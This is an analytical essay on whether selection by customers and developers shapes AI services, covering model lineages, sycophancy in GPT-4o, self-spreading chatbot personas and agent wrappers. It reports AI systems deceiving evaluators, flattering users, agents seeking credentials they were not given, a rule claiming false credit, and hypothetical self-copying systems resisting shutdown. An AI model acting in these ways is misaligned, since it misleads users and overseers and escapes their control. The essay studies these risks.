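Suppose half of all AI services are hard to cancel (z = 1) and half are easy to cancel (z = 0), and copying is exact. If each hard-to-cancel service leaves 1.1 copies and each easy one leaves 1.0, the covariance is 0.025 and w_avg is 1.05. The share of hard-to-cancel services rises by 0.025/1.05, from 50% to 52.4%. If customers have learned to avoid such services, the numbers of copies may be reversed, in which case the share falls to 47.6%. The equation holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether undesirable traits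 help an AI spread. That input has to come from somewhere else, and it is roughly what Cowen wanted a model to supply.

He asked in particular for the assumption that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first. Most people do not try to hire ruthless assistants, he observed, so it is unclear why they would choose ruthless AIs. He also asked for the assumption that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which one party pays another for results without being able to watch all of its work. If AIs shirked completely under such contracts, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection. Payment gives a translation model no incentive, so for bounded services the contract would have to bind the firm that sells the model.

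Later models bear on the assumption about pleasing people. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AIs that design their successors. His model replaces random mutations with a branching tree of possible designs, and each system chooses among the branches open to it. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over time in this model. That weakens the analogy with biology, where Hendrycks expects variation to produce steady adaptation.

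Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. For example, suppose an honest system with an ability of 8 scores 8, while a deceptive system with an ability of 6 scores 9 because it fools evaluators into adding 3 points. If they keep the system with the higher score, they keep the less able one. A test that measured only ability would favor the honest system, and Harris suggests that purely objective criteria for reproduction could reduce the risk. So people may reliably copy the AIs that please them, as Cowen assumed, and still select for deception.

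*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AIs as two populations that affect each other. In the model, benefiting humans reduces an AI's immediate reproduction but may strengthen people's ability to support AI systems. The AIs need not reason about human welfare or decide to cooperate. The paper's main warning is that below a minimum "targeting accuracy", selection favours no alignment at all, even among AI lineages that cannot restore themselves.

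An example shows why there might be such a minimum. Suppose there are 100 aligned AIs and 100 unaligned ones, the aligned group loses 10 copies by being aligned, and people's support adds 30 copies in total. If a fraction a of this support goes to the aligned group and the rest to the unaligned group, the aligned group ends with 90 + 30a copies and the unaligned group with 130 − 30a. The aligned group ends up larger only if a is greater than two thirds. People who cannot tell which systems helped them will support the wrong ones too often, even if all of the copying depends on them.

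In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents built on language models answered arithmetic problems in a small artificial market and evolved undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The proposed explanation is that such traits can share a cause with traits the market does reward, just as chickens bred for rapid growth often have weak legs. The researchers designed the market to meet the conditions for evolution and to produce correlated traits, so the experiment shows that this can happen with language models but not how often it would happen in a real market.

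These models support parts of Hendrycks's argument, but in them, whether selection leads to harmful selfishness depends on circumstances such as how well people can judge what they are copying.

### What might be selected

The answer also depends on what gets copied. The table lists six candidates, from a single running program to the habits of the company that sells it.

| Candidate | What gets copied | Who copies it | Where variation comes from | What decides success |
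|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Usually just the files it started from, sometimes its memory as well | The company that hosts it, often with software that adds instances when demand rises | Different users, memories and random choices | Current demand, and whether anyone saves its memory |
| Model weights | The file of parameters | Developers, cloud companies and people who download the file | Training, further training and merging with other models | Performance, cost, licence terms and ease of adaptation |
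| Prompt or persona | Text that brings out a certain character or way of working | Users and developers who paste and post it, sometimes with a model's help | Edits by people and rewriting by models | Whether it works on current models and whether people want to share it |
| Wrapper code | The program that adds a goal, memory, tools and a budget | Programmers and coding agents | Edits, repairs and new combinations | Reliability, running costs and ease of use |
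| Product line | Features and designs that pass from one version to the next | The firm, and rivals that imitate it | Product teams, tests and customers' requests | Sales, renewals and the trouble of switching |
| Firm's routines | Ways of setting prices, hiring and choosing investments | Managers, staff who change jobs, and rivals | Experiments, mistakes and imperfect imitation | Profits, and whether people can see what caused them |

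The running instance is the weakest candidate for the unit of selection. If one instance of a translation service happens to do a better job than the others, the next instance still starts from the same files and inherits nothing from it, unless somebody keeps its memory. In Dawkins's terms, a running instance is mostly a vehicle rather than a replicator.

Success in one row can come at the expense of another. A wrapper that can switch between models in a minute may win customers, but it also makes each model easier to replace. A firm might respond by training its model to work best with its own wrapper, so that customers who want one must take both.

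Miller and Drexler explain why firms' routines spread slowly. All the money a good management practice brings in goes to the people and firms that use it, so the practice cannot spend that money on spreading to more people. They call this an indirect market. In a direct market, the copied pattern itself would receive the earnings and could spend them on copies. All six rows of the table belong to indirect markets as long as people or firms keep the money.

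### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best public record of copying is for model weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to reconstruct their family trees. Most of the child models relevant here were made by fine-tuning, in which somebody trains a finished model further on new data. The trees also include quantized versions, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model can run on a smaller computer.

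One family tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The original has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, but only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some other trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. Models thus differ widely in how many descendants they have, and having many descendants is not the same as being widely used. The model with the most children was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, while the most downloaded was a detector of explicit images.

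To measure inheritance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata is the structured description on the site, including the model's licence, languages and task. They compared the terms in these descriptions, giving more weight to rare ones, and found that models in the same family are considerably more alike than random pairs.

They also found that siblings are more alike than parents and children, which we wouldn't expect from random mutation. Suppose each child differs from its parent in 15% of its traits, chosen at random. Two siblings would then both keep the parent's version of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of traits, so they would differ in up to 28%. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, many of them must have changed in the same direction.

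The licence changed in about 48,000 (14.98%) of the 320,065 cases in which a child model could have inherited its parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes between them ran in one direction, broadly from the restrictive licences of companies such as Google and Meta towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the agreement. When people replaced it, they most often chose licences with no such requirement, so some of them may have broken its terms. The task changed in 23% of cases, again mostly in one direction. Language support narrowed, usually to English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

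Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Some of the changes could instead come from tools that fill in documentation automatically. About 30% of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, and people who accept whatever a tool fills in will tend to make the same changes.

The study is good evidence that AI models show variation and heredity, but weaker evidence of selection. In the Price equation, a licence change between parent and child belongs to the term for changes during copying. Evidence of selection would have to show that permissive licences cause models to have more children, which the reported drift does not measure. The study used descriptions of the models rather than their weights, so it could have missed changes in behaviour. It also covered only recorded family links among models on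 a single platform.

### Personas that users spread

Prompts and personas are easier to copy, since anyone can paste a page of text into a chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters that encouraged their users to create more such characters. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they talk so much about spirals. They also talk about consciousness and their own awakening.

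Lopez looked by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden increase at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. Typically, a user announced that their AI had awakened, then began to post its manifestos, and sometimes set up a website or discussion group for it.

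Some users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", collections of information that would let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that a persona began to direct a project in about 30% of cases. It also describes users who moved a persona from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude.

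The phenomenon noticeably subsided after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7. Many users grieved and campaigned for the model's return, and OpenAI restored it within days. Their attachment helped keep the model running, whether or not it had any motives of its own.

Lopez thinks most of these personas are parasites, because they reinforce their users' false beliefs, but she does not think they necessarily plan to spread. She thinks the most likely explanation is that the models mostly stumbled on a self-perpetuating pattern. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, distinguishes the persona's intent from the pattern's fitness. A persona may sincerely want to live peacefully alongside people and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting them.

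One reader of Lopez's post objected that she had left out the users' reasons. Someone who believes that a conscious being is in distress, and that posting strange text will help it, is acting generously on a false belief. The reader compared her approach to an account of Christianity that describes how the Bible is copied but ignores what Christians believe. Another reader replied that personas that claim to be conscious will spread whether or not the claim is true. Both can be right, since the claim helps a persona spread only because people find it moving.

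A bigger difficulty is that the personas may not have inherited much from one another. Lopez reports that their major themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases. If GPT-4o simply tended to talk about spirals when people asked it about consciousness, thousands of users could have met similar personas without anybody passing anything on. The seeds that worked are evidence of copying, but Lopez tried only a few, and she does not report how often an ordinary question about consciousness produces the same result. Her sample also consists of people who posted in public, so it cannot show how common such personas were among ChatGPT users.

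Even so, seeds and spores are probably the closest of these examples to a computer virus, because their text helps persuade people to copy it. A bounded translation service has no similar way to get its users to spread it, although a more conversational service might acquire one by accident.

### Control over copying

An AI service can thus be subject to selection without any drive to reproduce, just as wheat was. Without that drive, the copying may be left to people. A translation service doesn't start itself, just as a navel orange tree has no descendants unless someone grafts it. But the floppy-disk virus had no drive either, and it still copied itself, so people also have to withhold the means of copying if they want to control it. A developer who lets a service rent servers and install itself on them has given it a virus's abilities, whether or not it wants to reproduce.

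People can also control each copy without controlling the trend. On Hugging Face, people changed licences one model at a time, and as far as anyone knows, nobody set out to produce the overall drift. A developer can lose control of a copy entirely once someone else has it. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o and bring it back a few days later because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled, but no company can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

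## Does selection by customers breed the same traits as natural selection?

A wolf that drives its rivals off a carcass gets more to eat and may raise more cubs. A dog that attacks people may leave no puppies, because its owners put it down or keep it from breeding. Both populations meet Lewontin's three conditions, but selection has pushed them in opposite directions. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use this contrast to answer Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AIs. They agree that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but deny that this reveals much about which traits will win, since that depends on who or what does the selecting.

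### Degrees of Darwinian selection

Their framework comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who grades evolving populations from typical Darwinian cases to marginal ones. He compares them on several dimensions at once, in what he calls a Darwinian space. One dimension is how faithfully features pass from parent to copy. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design make small changes in success, which allows a population to improve step by step.

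Empires are a marginal case because they have no clearly defined offspring, although the successful ones grow at their neighbours' expense. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich place AI development towards the marginal end, partly because developers copy innovations from one another, as Drexler observed, which mixes their designs' lines of descent. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, while organisms mostly change in small steps.

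Copying between lineages does not make the resulting traits any less harmful. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbours, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. If one firm finds that a confusing cancellation page keeps customers paying, its rivals could copy it within weeks.

Foresight is the dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Engineers can often predict what a change will do, and people decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of versions has the larger effect, because a breeder who picks the gentlest puppy from each litter will end up with gentle dogs even if all the variation is random.

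Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases. But Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where no one does the selecting. They accuse him of establishing natural selection in a broad sense that includes artificial selection, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

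### Breeders and customers

Domestication is selection in which people control which variants are copied. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are more fully domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

Boudry and Friederich argue that when a breeder selects intentionally, the breeder's preferences already explain traits such as the floppy ears of cocker spaniels. They therefore find it misleading to describe this kind of domestication from the replicator's side and say that the spaniels' genes trick people into breeding the dogs by producing floppy ears.

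They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, and these dogs can be dangerous even to their owners. An army that kept whichever AI system was best at killing would have a domesticated system in the technical sense. They argue that the traits of domesticated AI follow the selectors' wishes, so domestication offers no reassurance when those wishes are harmful.

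*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language essay on the same argument, adds that domestication changes animals only superficially. Docile cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse because thousands of years of breeding have not removed an instinct that evolved in the wild. AI developers do not have to start with a wild animal, so Boudry thinks they should aim for systems with no trace of such an instinct.

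Charles Darwin recognised unconscious selection as a form between natural selection and methodical selection, in which people set out to change a breed. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals or plants and change the breed without meaning to, as early farmers did with wheat. Customers belong mostly in this category. Someone who renews a chatbot subscription likes the chatbot and is probably not thinking about how the renewal will affect the next model. The company that trains the next model can plan ahead, but it has a commercial reason to follow what customers like.

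Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a capable AI might work out how people are selecting it and hide its selfish aims. They answer that this is circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish to do so. For the process to count as Darwinian, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this.

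The answer resolves the concern about scheming, but a product will sell better if it makes customers overrate it, whether or not it has aims to hide.

Boudry and Friederich would agree with Hendrycks if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would be feral, like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. After many generations of this competition, Boudry and Friederich would expect systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, selection might not be blind, since intelligent systems could plan their own development. Boudry and Friederich still regard unsupervised reproduction as a grave danger and want people to keep control of every decision to copy.

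### Safe aeroplanes and safe reactors

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as an example of how fierce competition need not make products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, so an airline that neglects it risks losing them. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

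Nuclear power is their other example. It now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.

Aviation and nuclear power support different conclusions. Airline passengers share the danger and hear about every major crash, so they can reward safety directly, although regulators and engineers also deserve credit. A household cannot tell from the electricity it buys whether a well-run reactor produced it. Boudry attributes nuclear power's safety record partly to public fear of radiation, which he thinks has made the rules excessive. The nuclear example is good evidence that governments can make a dangerous industry safe, but little evidence that customers would do so by themselves.

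Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons AI may be harder to control than nuclear reactors. Reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but general AI systems have so many uses that nobody can list all the ways they might go wrong. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of a large neural network. They reply that wide use will bring wide testing, and that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. They think neither difficulty makes selection favour selfishness.

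Breeding is less reassuring about safety in general. Boudry and Friederich mention that new varieties of potato have often been poisonous. Growers can select only for traits they notice, so they can improve size and flavour while missing a toxin. People choosing a chatbot could miss a dangerous trait in the same way.

### Teeth, armor and wary customers

In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler asked what different kinds of competition reward. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no other strategy can invade once most of a population follows them.

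In biology, they argue, the stable strategy is "teeth and armor". Animals have to eat other living things, which in turn have to avoid being eaten. "Teeth" covers anything that helps a predator, including a cheetah's legs, and "armor" covers anything that protects prey, including a skunk's smell. Each improvement on one side creates pressure for an improvement on the other, which often consumes a lot of resources. Trees evolved through a similar race. They put much of their energy into tall trunks to reach the light before their neighbours do, though plants that cooperated could cover the same ground with something like grass or moss.

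In an idealised market, participants can't prey on each other. A program that needs a resource has to offer the resource's owner something in return. Miller and Drexler were designing markets for software, where rules can be impossible to break, and they relied on three rules.

- No theft. Programs are sealed off from one another, so one can obtain another's resources only if the owner agrees to transfer them.
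- Reliable identities. Cryptography stops a program from selling its work under another's trademark.
- A conserved currency. Only the mint can create money, so a trade moves money around without adding to it.

They argue that the stable strategy under these rules is to be "productive and wary", which means doing honest work as a seller and checking what one gets as a buyer. No simple rule can identify every broken promise, so the rules cannot prevent fraud and buyers have to detect it themselves.

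The reasoning comes from a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose on each move whether to cooperate or cheat. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat scores 5 and the other player 0. Cheating always scores more than cooperating in a single move. But the games averaged 200 moves, and the winner was TIT FOR TAT, a simple program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move.

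Two copies of TIT FOR TAT score 600 each over 200 moves. Against a program that always cheats, TIT FOR TAT loses the first move and scores 199 to the cheat's 204. Two cheats score 200 each. If only a tenth of the population plays TIT FOR TAT and the rest always cheat, TIT FOR TAT averages 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 199, or about 239 points, while the cheats average about 200. If points determine how many copies each program has in the next round, TIT FOR TAT will spread. Cheats do well only while enough other players always cooperate.

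A seller who delivers a worthless product is cheating in the same sense, and a customer who leaves is retaliating. Suppose an honest company makes $10 a month from each subscriber and loses 5% of them a month for unrelated reasons. The average subscriber stays 20 months and brings in $200. A company that cheats makes $15 a month. If another 5% of its subscribers notice and leave each month, the average subscriber stays 10 months and brings in $150, so honesty is more profitable. If only 1% notice, the average subscriber stays nearly 17 months and brings in $250. Miller and Drexler recognised that checking is expensive and that many customers buy only once, so they expected reputation agencies, such as the magazine Consumer Reports, to do some of the checking for everyone.

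AI companies operate in markets where all three rules are weaker. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used what Miller and Drexler would call teeth when they looked for credentials that nobody had given them. Miller and Drexler's comparison therefore supports the domestication argument only to the extent that property is secure and customers can recognise bad work.

### Making EURISKO's parasite pay

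EURISKO shows what the currency rule adds. In that program, one rule of thumb reached the top score by naming itself as a creator of other rules' discoveries. A high score brought a rule more computing time, and rules could raise their scores without giving anything up, so this one lost nothing by its false claim. Lenat solved the problem by freezing some of the scoring rules, but the frozen parts could no longer improve.

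Miller and Drexler proposed to make every rule pay for its computing and for any help from other rules. A rule that used another would pay the other's running costs plus a royalty, which the other rule's creators would divide as they had agreed beforehand. A rule that had contributed nothing could not collect a share by adding its name later.

Suppose each rule starts with 100 credits and pays 5 credits for each turn it runs. The parasite has nothing to sell, so it runs out after 20 turns. Now suppose it is paired with another rule, and each gives the other a high rating and pays it 10 credits a turn. These payments cancel out. The pair starts with 200 credits and spends 10 a turn on computing, so it also runs out after 20 turns. A ring of 50 such rules would last just as long, because trading within the ring brings in no outside money. The method therefore removes parasites without anyone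 having to identify them.

The currency rule also leaves all the judging to whoever supplies the money, which in Miller and Drexler's proposal is ultimately the people who use the software. They expected useful rules to sometimes support useless ones by mistake, and trusted competition to correct this over time. But a rule that persuades human users to pay for worthless work stays solvent, so the currency rule cannot remove it.

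### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

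Like EURISKO's interest score, a thumbs-up is free to give. But charging users for it would not have solved the problem, because they liked the answers and might well have paid.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Users in a small trial liked the model, and the company's standard tests looked good, although none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on Friday, 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

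Boudry and Friederich could point to the withdrawal as an example of domestication, because people noticed an unwanted trait and removed it in less than a week. OpenAI also promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good, which gives its experts more power to override customers' preferences. But the episode also involved the kind of selection that worries Drexler, because a trait that helped the model win approval got through every test and OpenAI caught it only after release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

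### Measuring the preference for flattery

A milder form of the trait is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was to blame in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

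The researchers then tested what flattery does to people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model over eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The pattern was the same in an experiment in which 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, but the effects on judgment were larger.

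Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the research in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The human answers in the preprint came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. These people may be blunter than a friend, so some of the gap could be due to whose answers were used for comparison.

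These results weaken the argument that wary customers will keep services honest. In the subscription example, cutting corners fails when subscribers notice and leave, but flattery may persuade them to stay. If flattery costs nothing to provide and reduces the share of subscribers who leave each month from 5% to 4%, the average subscriber stays 25 months instead of 20 and brings in $250 instead of $200. Customers don't retaliate, because they believe they are getting better service. A reputation agency that asked users for ratings would make the problem worse by rewarding flattery.

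The experiments measured what people said they would do after a single reading or conversation, and people may tire of a chatbot that always agrees with them. The results also don't prove that customer choice made the models sycophantic. The GPT-4o update is better evidence of a causal link, but only for one model.

Some services leave little room for flattery because their mistakes come to light. A shop owner may not be able to judge a German translation, but a German customer who receives the wrong bowl will soon complain. Cheng and colleagues point out that personal questions usually have no agreed correct answer, so it is hard for users or developers to recognise flattery in any one reply. A service that answers such questions can still be bounded in time, resources and authority.

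### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Selection for pleasing people can also make a service harder to withdraw, as in August 2025, when users campaigned for GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users as a whole.

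People disagree about what drove the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) attributes it to grief at losing an attachment, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. But many users also had practical reasons. Lai describes people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and others who objected mainly to losing the choice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found attachment, doubts about the replacements and complaints about how OpenAI had made its decisions.

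The campaign delayed the model's retirement by about six months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That figure may understate demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some devoted users tried to preserve its character elsewhere.

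Their influence on later models may matter more than the delay. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it cited these improvements as one reason it could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A feature that users liked therefore passed to later models even though GPT-4o was retired. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but customers who choose between models by how a conversation feels may select for both traits.

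### People who are not customers

Flattery can also harm people who never use the service. When the participants in Cheng's experiments became less willing to apologise, some of the harm fell on the person they had quarrelled with, who had no say in which model they consulted. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If the user leaves satisfied and gives a thumbs-up, the answer counts as a success in the market even if it harmed the other person.

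Miller and Drexler say little about such harm to third parties. They argue that software markets can allocate resources such as processor time without anything like pollution, because each program pays for what it uses. Their argument covers the computing used to produce an answer, but not what people do with the answer. Military AI is the extreme case, since the buyer pays for harm to other people. Boudry thinks that even hostile governments would avoid AIs that might turn on their makers. That gives these governments a reason to select for obedience, but an obedient AI can still harm the people it is used against.

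Drexler himself drew the breeding comparison in *The Resource Frame*, where he worries mainly about selection for pleasing people. His example is social media, where algorithms chosen for holding people's attention have caused addiction and polarisation without pursuing any aims of their own. He fears that AI systems selected to give people what they appear to want could become so good at it that they damage human judgment and values, with catastrophic results.

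He also notes that breeding for human purposes tends to make animals less fit for the wild. Dairy cows give far more milk than their ancestors did, but they need people to look after them. A chatbot bred to please similarly depends on people, since it runs only while somebody pays for the computing. Flattery can make people more willing to pay, and so increase the number of copies, but it does not give the chatbot any way to pay for itself.

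## How does a bounded service become part of an autonomous agent?

An agent wrapper, which engineers usually call a harness, can call a model repeatedly so that the system as a whole works on one aim for months, even if the model only ever carries out bounded tasks.

### The parts of a wrapper

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the wrapper around the model in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The wrapper puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command on the user's computer. If the model requests a tool, the wrapper runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times and ends when the model returns a final message.

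The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends it the whole conversation each time. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, therefore attributes an agent's capability to the model, and its memory and reliability to the loop that calls the model.

Most parts of a wrapper loosen a bounded task's set output or its limits on time, resources or authority.

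| Part | What it does | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Turns one prompt into one reply | Keeps them all, since the call ends with the reply |
| Loop | Calls the model again with the result of the last step | Removes the limit on time |
| Stored goal | Puts the same aim into every prompt | Can replace a set output with an aim that has no end |
| Memory | Saves notes and results for later calls | Lets a plan last longer than any one call |
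| Tools | Carry out requests, such as sending an email | Extend the output from text to actions |
| Credentials | Give access to accounts, databases and payment cards | Widen authority |
| Budget | Pays for model calls and purchases | Widens resources, up to a cap if there is one |
| Stopping rule | Ends the loop | Restores the limit on time |

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the wrapper slightly differently and treat the goal as part of a particular run rather than a component of the agent. The same wrapper can therefore fix one bug and stop, or look for bugs indefinitely, depending on a sentence the user types.

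Limits on authority can also cover only some tools. The Codex wrapper confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the internet. Tools that users connect from outside have to enforce their own limits. An agent that can't delete a file on a laptop could still spend money through a payment tool.

The model often determines when the loop stops. In Codex, and in the wrapper that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the loop ends when the model delivers a result instead of taking another action. Developers can add a firm limit on turns, time or spending, but they sometimes forget to or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 repositories of agent software for loops that could keep making costly calls with no effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47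 projects. In one case, the wrapper kept calling the model as long as the model requested another web search, and the conversation grew longer each time.

Those 47 projects are fewer than 1% of the total, although the scan could find only faults visible in the code. Those faults were also accidental, whereas a company that wants an agent to run all year will leave out the time limit on purpose.

### An agent for renewals

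Suppose a company sells a language-learning app for $60 a year and uses an AI service to answer customers' messages. When someone complains about being charged twice, the service receives the message and the account record, returns a reply and stops. It has a few seconds to work and no authority to spend money.

The company then puts the same model into a wrapper with the goal "raise the share of subscribers who renew". The wrapper starts a run every morning. It has a file for notes, access to the subscriber list, an email account and permission to grant up to $5,000 a month in discounts.

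1. On the first morning, the wrapper sends the model the goal, the empty notes and the list of tools. The model asks for the names of subscribers whose year is about to end.
2. The wrapper fetches 400 names and calls the model again. The model proposes a test in which 200 people get a plain reminder and the other 200 get an offer of 20% off.
3. The wrapper sends the emails and saves the plan in the notes.
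4. A month later, a new call receives the notes and the results. Of the people who got the reminder, 120 have renewed, against 140 of those who got the offer. The model adds to the notes that discounts work and proposes one for everybody.

The reminder brought in $7,200 (120 renewals at $60), and the discount brought in $6,720 (140 renewals at $48). The discount raised the renewal rate from 60% to 70% but brought in $480 less than the reminder. The agent keeps offering it because its goal covered only renewals.

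Each call was ordinary. It took in text and returned text, and the call that judged the results had information about the test only because the notes described it. The next run would start from nothing if somebody deleted the notes, but a rival company's model could use them to continue the campaign if the company switched to it. Codex's wrapper likewise works with any model that uses a compatible interface. The lasting parts of this agent are mostly the goal, the notes and the permissions, which are all separate from the model.

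The goal also has no natural end, because a 70% renewal rate could always be raised to 71%. So the claim that bounded services have no drive to reproduce (R3) can be true of every call to the model while the company runs an agent that never finishes its work. A 90-day limit would make the agent a bounded service again.

### Why buyers might prefer agents

The company could have asked the AI for advice and left every action to a manager. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition will push companies away from this arrangement. He uses "tool AI" to mean one that only supplies information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. He expects agents to beat a person working with a tool AI because agents act faster, cost less and learn better.

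His argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose the model writes an email in 5 seconds and the manager takes 2 minutes to check it, so each email takes 125 seconds. Even an infinitely fast model would speed up the process by only about 4%. Removing the manager's check would make the process 25 times faster. As models get faster, people account for more of the remaining delay, and the speedup from removing them grows.

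Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person's checks cause half the delay, improving the program can at most double the firm's speed. He also describes chess matches between teams made up of people and computers. At first the players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

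*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that it be turned into an agent. When someone asks an AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the AI is one of the resources they have, so the best plan may be to let it act. A manager who asks a chatbot how to raise renewals could easily be advised to automate the emails.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler's report, the AI researcher Richard Ngo applied the argument about speed to chief executives. He argued that a firm has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. Ngo expected such a firm to merge its services into one system and perhaps give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". He reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

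Ngo also doubted that difficult work divides neatly into services. While writing his comments, he had to maintain and update an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how separate services would share such an impression. A service that coordinated the others would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans, so it might itself be an unbounded agent.

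Wrappers have since provided a partial answer. A wrapper can send every call to one general model and keep the overall impression in shared notes, so nobody has to divide the work among specialists. But this is also roughly what Ngo predicted when he wrote that services with overlapping abilities would be more efficient as a single system. A translation program in 2019 could not have run a sales campaign, whatever its instructions, but a general model can, so its limits have to come from the wrapper.

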